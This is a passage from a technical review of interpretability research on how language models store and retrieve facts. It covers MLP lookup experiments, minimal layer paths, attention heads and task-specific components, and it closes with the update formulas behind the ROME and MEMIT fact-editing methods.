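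To find out where the lookup ends, the Google DeepMind researchers built such a formula from the weights of an important head, L16H20, and applied it to the vector at the last name token. The formula gave the correct sport out of the three for 98% of athletes at layer 16, and for about 90% at layer 6. They then removed all the text before the name and the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards. The remaining MLP layers still gave the correct sport for 85% of athletes by layer 6, and for up to 94% when more layers ran. The model evidently looks up an athlete's sport even when nothing in the text mentions sport.

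The figure of five layers is approximate. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, and the researchers say they could have ended the lookup almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They chose layer 6 because the gains shrink after about layer 5, and they believe later MLP layers mainly strengthen a sport that is already represented.

The same experiments show that several subject heads share a source. L16H20 copies the sport to the end of the prompt and also writes it to the last name token, where later heads read it. The next five most important heads got much of their information about the sport from what L16H20 wrote there. One of them is L21H9, which Chughtai and colleagues also list as a subject head for sports. These heads add separately to the score of "basketball", but a fault in L16H20 would weaken all of their contributions.

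### Why the neurons resisted explanation

Nanda and colleagues began with the simplest account, in which individual neurons respond only to full names, like the "Michael Jordan" neuron in Beckmann's idealised example. Because a separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, they supposed that each neuron serves many athletes and each athlete has many neurons. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but the other neurons would outweigh its error. On this account, the lookup would itself be a sum of independent, imprecise parts, much like additive recall at the end of the prompt.

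The Google DeepMind researchers tested the account in several ways, and it failed each time. If the neurons worked independently, MLP layers 2 to 6 would not depend on one another's output. But when the researchers replaced what one of these layers passed to another with its average value, predictions became noticeably worse, especially for connections that started at layer 2. This result alone is not decisive, because layer 2 might only make the same change to every name, and later layers might rely on that change.

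The account also implies that the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan should matter for every fact about him that the model can produce. The researchers took nine facts about Jordan and set the neurons in the five layers to their average values, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between effects on the year the NBA drafted him and effects on the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

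A further test asked which neurons do the work of combining the two names. For a neuron's activation a, the researchers calculated

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael, other surname) − a(other first name, Jordan) + a(neither name)

The excess is zero for a neuron that responds to the two names separately and adds the responses, and positive for one that responds only to the full name. In the median case, the neurons that passed the sport directly to L16H20 accounted for only about 23% of the total excess, so earlier neurons must have done much of the combining. The researchers consider this strong evidence, though they warn that the experiment involved many subjective choices.

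The researchers also considered a two-step account, in which the first MLP layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers look up the code. A linear classifier could identify the sport 50% of the time from the name's tokens alone, compared with 33% for guessing, and it improved steadily from layer to layer. This counts against pure scrambling, which would hide the sport until the lookup began. But the MLP layers blend the two names far more than the same layers with shuffled weights, so the account may be partly true, and the researchers found this partial version very hard to disprove.

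One neuron, L5N6045, did have a recognisable role, responding more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Setting it to its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron helps, but the model mostly works without it. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

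Nanda and colleagues gave up after six or seven person-months. They think memorisation itself may be the obstacle. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict what George Brett plays, so training doesn't favour meaningful intermediate steps that a researcher could recognise. They also acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few for a study of five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had helped turn him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. When a reader suggested that the five layers might all be doing the same computation, he replied that they depend on one another and do not work in parallel.

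### Finding the layers that one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) counted layers rather than studying neurons. For each fact, they looked for a minimal path, which is a set of layers that is enough to process the subject's tokens but is no longer enough if any layer is removed. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts built by Meng and colleagues. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token.

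Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". To find out when the model has finished processing the name, the researchers use an operation called lock, which copies the name's vectors at one layer into all higher layers so that they no longer change. If the researchers lock the vectors too early, the model produces something generic, such as "The". Layer 9 is the first at which the locked vectors lead to "German", so the path need not go beyond it.

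A second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip layers below that point. The researchers also run the model with a similar name, Bill Gates, for whom it answers "English". They then send Merkel's vectors directly from one layer on the proposed path to the next, and fill the skipped layers with the vectors for Gates. Any later token that attends to the name at a skipped layer therefore gets the vectors for Gates. If the answer is still "German", those layers did not need to process Merkel's name.

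The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest jump that works at each step:

1. Starting from the name's embedding, a jump straight to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English".
2. A jump to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
3. From layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8.
4. The search continues until locking the newest vectors gives "German", or until it reaches layer 9.

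Leaving out a layer from the finished path would mean making a longer jump, and the search has already found that such jumps fail.

The researchers call the result the primary path. They then looked for an alternative by repeating the search without the upper limit, so the path could end anywhere in the model.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| **Primary paths** | | |
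| Mean length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean final layer, counting from 0 | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| **Alternative paths** | | |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length, counting the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer, counting from 0 | 13.93 | 18.06 |
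| Mean number of layers skipped | 6.46 | 10.4 |

Without the embedding, an average fact needs about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. The other figures are consistent with this. A LLaMA path that ends at layer 4.61 spans 5.61 layers plus the embedding, and subtracting the 0.7 skipped layers leaves 5.91, including the embedding. The same calculation works for the other columns except Qwen's alternative paths, where it gives about 9.6 skipped layers instead of 10.4.

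The paper's title calls factual retrieval non-contiguous, which describes Qwen better than LLaMA. In about two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths, the name passes through the first few layers in order, and the search finds none that can be skipped.

Path lengths also vary widely around the averages, with some paths in both models ending as late as layer 15 or even 20. Hochman and colleagues found occasional signs that broad facts, such as which continent a place is in, need fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters. But ranking the relations by path length gave different orders for the two models, and for primary and alternative paths.

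Most of the prompts, including the one about Merkel, state the relation before the name, so the layers that process the name already have access to the relation. They don't in "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the name comes first. The researchers compared the two orders and found no strong trend except a difference in where LLaMA's paths end, but few of their prompts put the name first.

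These results are compatible with those of Yona and colleagues, who could often bring back facts about a person by switching on a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. That neuron acts in the first few layers, and all the later layers then process its output, so it can start the process without being the only step. The single-neuron effect was also much weaker in close relatives of the models that Hochman and colleagues used. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and switching on the neuron restored facts for only five of the 40 corresponding subjects.

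### How separate are the alternative paths?

An alternative path counts as different if it does not match the primary path exactly, so the two can share layers. The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% therefore do not mean that the models hold two separate copies of most facts.

Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of each primary path to the end of the corresponding alternative path. At least one of these hybrids worked for only 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, with averages of 2.75 and 4.13 successful combinations per prompt. In those cases, the layers at the end of the alternative path must be able to use the vector produced by the beginning of the primary path.

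The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. A search that prefers long jumps will tend to land in deep layers if nothing stops it. Depth also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When the researchers used the latest vectors for Merkel instead of those for Gates, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, and Qwen's at 20.87 instead of 18.06. Path lengths barely changed, with LLaMA's primary paths averaging 5.88 instead of 5.91. The number of layers a fact needs is therefore a more robust result than the location of the alternative paths.

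The search could also have missed paths. It tries the longest jump at each step instead of every combination of layers, and it uses only two upper limits. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their count of alternatives as a lower bound.

A more serious doubt is whether the alternative layers do anything when nobody intervenes. In an ordinary run, a deep layer never receives a name that has bypassed most of the layers below it. The researchers say the deeper paths may be leftovers from training that the model does not use to load facts. The experiment shows what those layers can do when an experimenter supplies the right input. In self-repair, by contrast, later components respond to damage without such help.

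An earlier study, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), claimed redundancy at the level of neurons. It describes sets of neurons that hold the same fact, such as that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. The model needs at least one neuron in the set to be active. The paper calls these neurons "degenerate", a biological term for parts that overlap only partially. Deleting one may leave the fact about Tanzania intact but damage another fact that the neuron helps store.

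### Why the final vector is often not enough

Locking the name's vectors at the end of a primary path preserves the answer by definition, but the layers below still hold the correct name during that test. Hochman and colleagues tested whether the final vectors would be enough if the lower layers held Bill Gates instead, and they also tried several variations. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer.

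| What the model receives at the name's position | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path as normal, then the wrong name in all later layers | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| The wrong name up to the end of the path, then the final vectors | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| The final vectors in the path's layers and all later ones, with the wrong name in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
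| The final vectors in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that the model almost always needs the right name above the end of the path. The second row shows that this is often not enough, since in 44.5% of LLaMA's primary paths and 56.05% of Qwen's, the final vectors could not restore the answer when the lower layers held the wrong name. Later tokens must therefore pick up something from the name before the model has finished processing it.

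Putting the final vectors into every layer removes the wrong name entirely, but Qwen's primary paths then fail more often than in the second row. Having the right person's information at every layer is evidently not enough either. Perhaps the lower layers cannot use vectors that the higher layers have already processed.

To see which layers pass information to later tokens, the researchers gave each path layer the wrong name as input but restored its correct output at the name's position. If the model still answered correctly, that layer only had to transform the name's own vectors. In LLaMA, 50.1% of primary paths had at least one layer that also had to pass information directly to later tokens. These paths averaged 7.4 steps, compared with 4.4 for the other primary paths. Among alternative paths, 80.6% had such a layer. In Qwen, 63.8% of primary paths and 82.4% of alternative paths did.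 About 15% of all paths needed the right name as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because they did not expect the model to have worked out the answer by then.

The model also rarely seems to identify the subject before retrieving the fact. The researchers copied vectors from each path into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model state the subject's full name. The model did so for at least one vector from only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The vectors could still identify the person in a form that this prompt cannot reveal.

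### Serial steps, spare routes and sums

The minimal paths are weaker evidence of serial computation than they seem, because the measure is all-or-nothing. Each layer in a path works on the output of the one before, and leaving one out loses the answer, but layers that contribute independently could also all be necessary. Suppose four layers each independently add 1 to the score of "German", while the wrong name in the skipped layers gives "English" a score of 3.5. All four layers together give "German" a score of 4, which is enough, but any three give it only 3, so every layer would count as necessary.

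Cutting the connections between MLP layers in Pythia gives better evidence of serial computation, because the researchers left each layer's direct route to the later heads intact. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar dependence in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. They hid the subject and the answer, then restored parts of the original run. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the answer's probability, restoring any single MLP layer gave at most about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.781, more than three times the sum of eight effects of 0.03. Adding the first layer's attention raised this to 0.943. Measuring in probabilities may exaggerate the gap. Because LLaDA-8B has access to the relation while it processes the subject, its early layers may also have more to combine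 than Pythia's.

The alternative paths are evidence of redundancy. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that needing several steps could explain why editing a fact sometimes works at unexpected layers.

Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about additive recall. They measure whether "German" remains the top answer, but not how much each component adds to its score at the end of the prompt, or whether some components raise the scores of all languages and others raise the scores of everything associated with Merkel. A model could load a fact through five dependent layers and then read it out through several heads whose contributions add up. This would be consistent with the finding that later tokens often depend on the name at more than one depth, because heads in different layers would read different stages of the same vector. The finding would also be consistent with a single late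 head that combines what earlier heads had collected.

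## Does the finding hold in other models and for other ways of asking?

Chughtai and colleagues made nearly all their measurements on one model, Pythia-2.8b, with one kind of prompt, an unfinished sentence after the word "Fact:". They also looked briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, using two of their ten relations, sports and countries. In all three models, the strongest heads included subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads.

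This check covered only attention heads. The researchers did not publish the MLP layers' share of the score in these models, or the effect of removing each group of components. They mention smaller Pythia models but give no results for them. In Pythia-6.9b, they found a relation head that favoured the correct sport, so the same kinds of head may be less independent in a larger model.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, looked for similar heads in models that were still learning their facts. They invented people, gave each one a birth date, city, major, university and employer, and trained several models on their biographies. At each stage of training, they picked out the connections that together gave over 70% of the model's full performance. Among the components involved, they counted the mover heads (roughly equivalent to subject heads), relation heads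 and mixture heads. They report these counts for GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

In these experiments, the middle and later layers learned to extract answers before the lower layers learned to enrich the subjects. The counts suggest that the three kinds of head are not unique to Pythia, but they do not measure how much each kind adds to an answer's score, which is what the claim of additive recall is about.

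### Early attention in Qwen models

The widest comparison between models concerns an earlier stage of recall, when a model loads facts at the subject's last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Five are GPT models, three are LLaMA models and five are Qwen models. DeepSeek made the other four by training Qwen and LLaMA models to imitate its reasoning model R1. For each model, the researchers used 100 facts that the model completed correctly.

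They began with causal tracing, restoring the output of either attention or the MLP at one layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs did the most to recover the answer, as Meng and colleagues had found in GPT models. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model made from it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

The researchers then tried severing, as Meng and colleagues had. They restored the subject's vector but kept one layer's attention or MLP output in its noised state. If the answer then recovers less, the restored information must have been acting through that output. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when they severed the layer where the effect was most concentrated.

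| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

The tests gave conflicting results for the two Qwen-based models. Restoring early attention helped a lot, but severing it did almost no harm. The researchers explain that information blocked in one attention layer can reach the token through another, whereas an MLP layer works on one position at a time and provides no such alternative route.

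They therefore tried a harsher intervention, setting the output of five adjacent layers to zero at the subject's last token. They measured subject enrichment much as Geva and colleagues had, by comparing the top 50 tokens with Wikipedia passages, but also counted words that were only close in meaning. Zeroing early MLP layers lowered this count substantially in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention layers also lowered it substantially. The researchers trust this result over the severing test and conclude that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

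Another explanation fits all three tests. Early attention could be collecting what the MLP layers need to recognise the subject, such as the earlier words of a name. Restoring its output would then help by giving the MLP layers the right input again, and zeroing it would leave them without the input they need to retrieve the fact. Severing attention would often have little effect, because the restored vector would already contain what attention had collected.

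Results from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the 17 models, support this explanation. Yona and colleagues could often bring back facts about a person in that model by switching on one MLP neuron in the first few layers, which would be surprising if early attention held the facts. But when the researchers repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, early attention still mattered more in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. Attention doesn't have to assemble a name in these cases, although it could still be collecting other words from earlier in the sentence.

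The division between model families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed noticeably in GPT-2 Large. Zeroing early attention did clear damage in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from DeepSeek gave inconsistent results. In the restoration test on the full range of Qwen sizes, both early attention and early MLP layers contributed.

The researchers could not explain the difference by MLP layer size, the number or type of attention heads, or vocabulary size. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and relies on early MLP layers, while early attention matters more both in Qwen models with 336 heads and in those with 1,920. DeepSeek's models generally behaved like the models they were built from, so the pattern probably arises in the original training and survives later training.

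The comparison undermines the assumption that every model loads its facts mainly in the MLP layers, as the GPT models seem to. It doesn't count against additive recall, which concerns how a model reads facts out after loading them.

### Two routes to one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best evidence from a commercial model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million features, units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers could then trace which features increased the activity of others, and which made the answer more likely.

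One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the main, two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The trace also showed direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

The researchers tested the two-step route in the original model by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

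The wrong answers follow the same pattern as in the invented Colosseum example. But the Texas features depend on the Dallas features, so Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to combine serial steps with a sum.

The direct connections have weaker support, because the experiments tested the Texas step and did not isolate these connections. They also can't have been strong enough to determine the answer alone, because the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced Texas with California, even though Dallas was still in the prompt. The two routes aren't independent either, since both start from Dallas.

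The result for a simpler prompt is closer to what Chughtai and colleagues found. When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan, and another ran from the word "sport" to features that make sports in general more likely as answers. These two routes correspond well to the contributions of subject heads and relation heads in Pythia-2.8b. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined.

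The researchers did not find a simple sum everywhere they expected one. When the model wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the line. The researchers had expected features for the rhyme and features for the meaning to jointly make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. This result shows that their method can reveal other arrangements, which makes the two routes to "basketball" more convincing.

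The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The substitute also reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it cannot show why a head reads from one word rather than another. The basketball example shows that this model has two routes to the answer, but not how much each contributes to the answer's score.

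### No full repeat on a recent model

No known study repeats the full additive analysis on a model released in 2025 or 2026. A full repeat would have to split each attention head's contribution by the part of the prompt it comes from, compare the correct answer with wrong answers that fit either the subject or the relation, and test whether the contributions stay the same when other components change.

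Popovič and Färber came closest to testing this by splitting attention heads' outputs by source in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. However, their scores for individual heads and words explain their classifier's decisions, not the language model's choice of object.

Work on other models suggests that they might not match Pythia-2.8b in every detail. In Pythia, the MLP layers at the end of the prompt promoted much the same countries or sports whatever the subject. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and other models on questions with several correct answers, such as the cities of a country. It found that later MLP layers used information about the subject to promote the answers and suppress the subject's own name. If the same is true of questions with one answer, the MLP layers in these models do more than Pythia's to separate the correct answer from other candidates. The difference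 could also come from the task, because a model that is listing answers has to keep track of those it has already given.

### The same fact in six kinds of task

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from prompts that the model completes with the object itself. People also ask models to choose between answers or to judge whether a statement is true. If a model used the same stored fact for every kind of question, learning the fact in one form should make it available in the others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this prediction in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training.

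They took 230 facts from five relations, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play, and asked for each fact in six kinds of task with ten wordings each. They counted a fact as retrieved when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They counted the model as competent at a task once it retrieved at least a quarter of the facts. Writing E for the first saved copy in which something happens, a single shared store implies:

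E(fact retrieved in this task) ≤ max[E(fact retrieved in any other task), E(model competent at this task)]

For example, suppose a model becomes competent at open questions at step 85,000 and first completes "The capital city of France is" correctly at step 200,000. It should then be able to answer "What is the capital city of France?" by step 200,000.

| Task | Model becomes competent | Facts retrieved on time |
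|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Answer an open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choose the right answer from four | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer from two | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judge a statement true or false | a late training stage for long texts | 65.3% |

Across 1,031 combinations of fact and task, the fact failed to appear on time in 47.9%. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but raising it to 0.8 lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%.

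Some of these failures could occur even with a single store. Recognising Paris among four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name, so a model with a weakly stored fact might choose the right answer but fail to produce it. The pattern of failures fits this explanation. When the model first retrieved a fact by producing the answer, the fact appeared on time in other tasks, excluding true-or-false judgements, in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks. When it first retrieved the fact by choosing an answer, the range was 3% to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that choosing requires less knowledge.

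The test also counts a fact as a failure if it appears even one saved copy late, and the copies from the main stage of training are about 14,000 steps apart. Still, many facts failed to carry over between two tasks that both require the model to produce the answer too, and weak storage is a less obvious explanation for those failures. The result rules out a store of facts that the model can use equally well in every task. The researchers tried to determine separately, by intervening in the model, whether different tasks use different parts of it.

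### Finding components for one fact in one task

Elhelo and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered for one fact in one task, such as the capital of France in an open question. They used two OLMo-2 and two Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped sentence completion, which doesn't suit models trained for conversation, and added two-step questions like the one about Dallas.

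For each fact and task, they trained a mask, which marks every head and neuron as selected or not. Training adjusted the mask to make this total as small as possible:

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + 10 × L(sparsity)

- The necessity term is small if setting the selected components to zero brings the probability of the right answer down to the level of guessing.
- The sufficiency term is small if the selected components can restore the answer after the researchers replace the subject's name with placeholder letters. To test this, they copy in the components' activations from a run with the real name.
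- The specificity term penalises any effect of either intervention on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task.
- The sparsity term penalises selecting many components.

The researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each mask from using components that an earlier mask had selected. They then tested the masks on wordings they had not used in training.

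When OLMo-2-7B was asked about the official languages of countries, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the intended fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the components' activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. These figures are averages over 22 well-known facts, because the researchers kept only facts the model could retrieve reliably in every task.

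The other models and relations gave similar results. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, zeroing the components cut accuracy by 10% to 93% on the intended fact and task and by at most 2% elsewhere. In the same model, the activations selected for filling in a country's language were less specific, since they also restored 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

The masks stayed mostly separate even when the researchers removed the rule that barred them from sharing components. The neurons selected for two tasks had an average overlap of only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. That is still more than expected by chance, since random selections from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004.

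### Separate parts or separate facts?

Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store with a different reading mechanism for each task could not produce these results. Damage to the store would harm the fact in every task, and damage to a reading mechanism would harm every fact in that task. Damaging the selected components did little of either, so they must be specific to a combination of fact and task.

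This is good evidence that such components exist. It does not show that the tasks have no shared store, because the specificity term penalizes selecting neurons that the tasks share. If some neurons helped recall the capital of France in every task, a successful mask would leave them out. The experiment would find only the parts that differ between tasks, however much the tasks shared.

The sufficiency test has a similar gap. An activation copied from a run with the real name contains whatever earlier components already computed about France. The selected components may be passing that information on, while the link between France and Paris is stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues accept that other parameters may contribute in ways the masks do not capture.

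Accuracy also depends only on whether the top answer is correct, so losing a modest contribution can make the model's answer wrong if another answer scores nearly as high. An 89% fall in accuracy is therefore possible even if the selected components supplied much less than 89% of the score and many other components also support the correct answer.

Tasks differed in how cleanly their components could be separated. The researchers scored each set of components 0 if it removed only its target, and higher the more the target survived or other performance changed. Scores averaged 0.11 for tasks that require producing an answer and 0.21 for tasks that require choosing or judging.

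In a further experiment, the models reasoned in writing before answering. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about which countries landmarks are in, zeroing a task's own components cut accuracy by 20% to 72% if the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% if it reasoned first. The researchers then zeroed another task's components, choosing the task for which this did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning.

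Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model reach a fact through the components of several tasks. The smaller loss from damaging a task's own components supports this. The larger loss from damaging another task's components is more ambiguous, because those components help produce up to 200 tokens of reasoning, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Two meanings of "additive"

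Elhelo and colleagues also reject what they call an additive model, but this is a different claim from the one that Chughtai and colleagues defend. It is a statistical model of how well OLMo-3-7B does on different combinations of fact and task:

ln p = μ + (effect of the fact) + (effect of the task) + (interaction) + (variation between wordings)

Here p is the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, and μ is the overall average. The interaction is zero if facts and tasks differ only in overall difficulty. It was reliably different from zero in every saved copy of the model. In the final version, it accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the task and 39% for differences in wording.

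Additive recall means that several components contribute to a single answer in a single prompt, which doesn't determine how their total changes from one task to another. Subject heads might contribute a lot to "Paris" in an open question and little when the model fills in a blank, while the reverse is true for "Madrid". Both answers would still be sums in both tasks, but the interaction between fact and task would be large. A model that looked up each fact in a single neuron would have no additive recall, yet it could have zero interaction if switching tasks made every fact harder or easier by the same amount.

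Converting scores to probabilities can also create an interaction. In this invented example, the right answer has one rival. A strong fact adds 4 to the answer's lead in either task, and the easy task adds 4 for either fact.

| | Weak fact | Strong fact | Gain in ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | lead 0, ln p = −0.693 | lead 4, ln p = −0.018 | 0.675 |
| Easy task | lead 4, ln p = −0.018 | lead 8, ln p = −0.0003 | 0.018 |

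The leads are perfectly additive, but the gain in log probability is nearly 40 times as large in the hard task, because the probability in the easy task is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. This effect could account for some of the 23%, so that figure is weaker evidence for separate stores than the masks are.

The experiments with masks are more relevant to additive recall, because they suggest that the contributing components change with the task. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model answers with an option's number. A head that raises the score of "Paris" cannot directly raise the score of that number, so other components have to match the city to its number. The shares Chughtai and colleagues measured therefore apply to sentence completion. The researchers left other kinds of prompt to future work.

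### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A prompt can also supply a false answer. After "The Colosseum is in France. The Colosseum is in the country of", a model could copy "France" from the prompt or recall "Italy". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick in 2023, and Ortu and colleagues in 2024, found that some attention heads promoted the copied answer and others the recalled one, and that the model's answer depended on which group had the stronger effect.

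Ortu and colleagues proposed that the heads favouring the true answer work by suppressing the false one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers the simpler possibility that these heads suppress copying in general, in which case they would also suppress a true answer that appeared in the prompt. One of these heads, L10H7, is probably the GPT-2 head that Lv and colleagues found suppressing the country's name in prompts about capitals, which fits the simpler account. Strengthening the heads that favoured memory had a limited effect in Pythia-1.4B, where Yu and colleagues never raised the share of true answers above 20%.

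Dotsinski and Thakur (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. The score of the false answer dropped markedly when the prompt did not repeat the false statement word for word. Intervening on the heads that Ortu and colleagues had identified was also ineffective for subject areas rare in the original set of prompts.

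## Does locating a fact tell an editor where to change it?

A false statement in a prompt changes the answer only for that prompt. To change what a model recalls across prompts, an editor has to alter its weights. Locate-then-edit methods choose which weights to change by first locating the fact in the model. The best known are ROME, which Meng and colleagues published alongside causal tracing, and MEMIT, their later method for changing many facts at once. Both edit early to middle MLP layers, where causal tracing had shown the strongest average effects at the subject's last token.

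### How ROME writes one fact

ROME changes W, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. The method treats W as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token. Geva and colleagues used "key" differently, for one row of the first matrix.

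Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Colosseum in France. The editor records the key k* for "Colosseum" and then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that leads to "France". With all the weights fixed, the editor replaces the layer's output with a trial vector and adjusts that vector until the later layers produce "France", with various random texts in front of the prompt. A penalty discourages changes to other predictions. This search does not identify the old fact, so v* can be any vector that produces "France", even while other layers still supply "Italy".

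It remains to change W so that k* produces v* and other keys produce nearly the same values as before. Let the columns of K be keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the problem for the new matrix Ŵ as:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

If the original W is already the best fit to the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector that enforces the constraint. Writing C for KKᵀ and multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives Ŵ = W + Λk*ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then determines Λ, and the result is:

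Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is a rank-one update, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The column, v* − Wk*, is called the residual and is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives. The row determines which keys receive that difference. Since nobody has a list of all the keys a layer handles, editors estimate the covariance term, C, from a large sample of ordinary text.

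A different key k receives the fraction k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) of the residual. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first active in most text and the second rarely active, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* is (1, 1), a key that uses only the first neuron receives about 1% of the residual, and one that uses only the second receives about 99%. Without the covariance term, each would receive 50%. The update therefore acts mainly through neurons that other text rarely activates.

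*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used this fraction to measure how much of an English edit reaches the same subject in another language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu.

### How MEMIT spreads the change

MEMIT drops the requirement that each new key produce exactly its new value. It minimises the error on old and new pairs together, which gives

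Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are their residuals. C now also includes a factor that sets how much weight the old pairs receive. For one fact in one layer, the update delivers q/(1 + q) of the residual, where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. If q is 4, the layer delivers 80% of the change the editor asked for.

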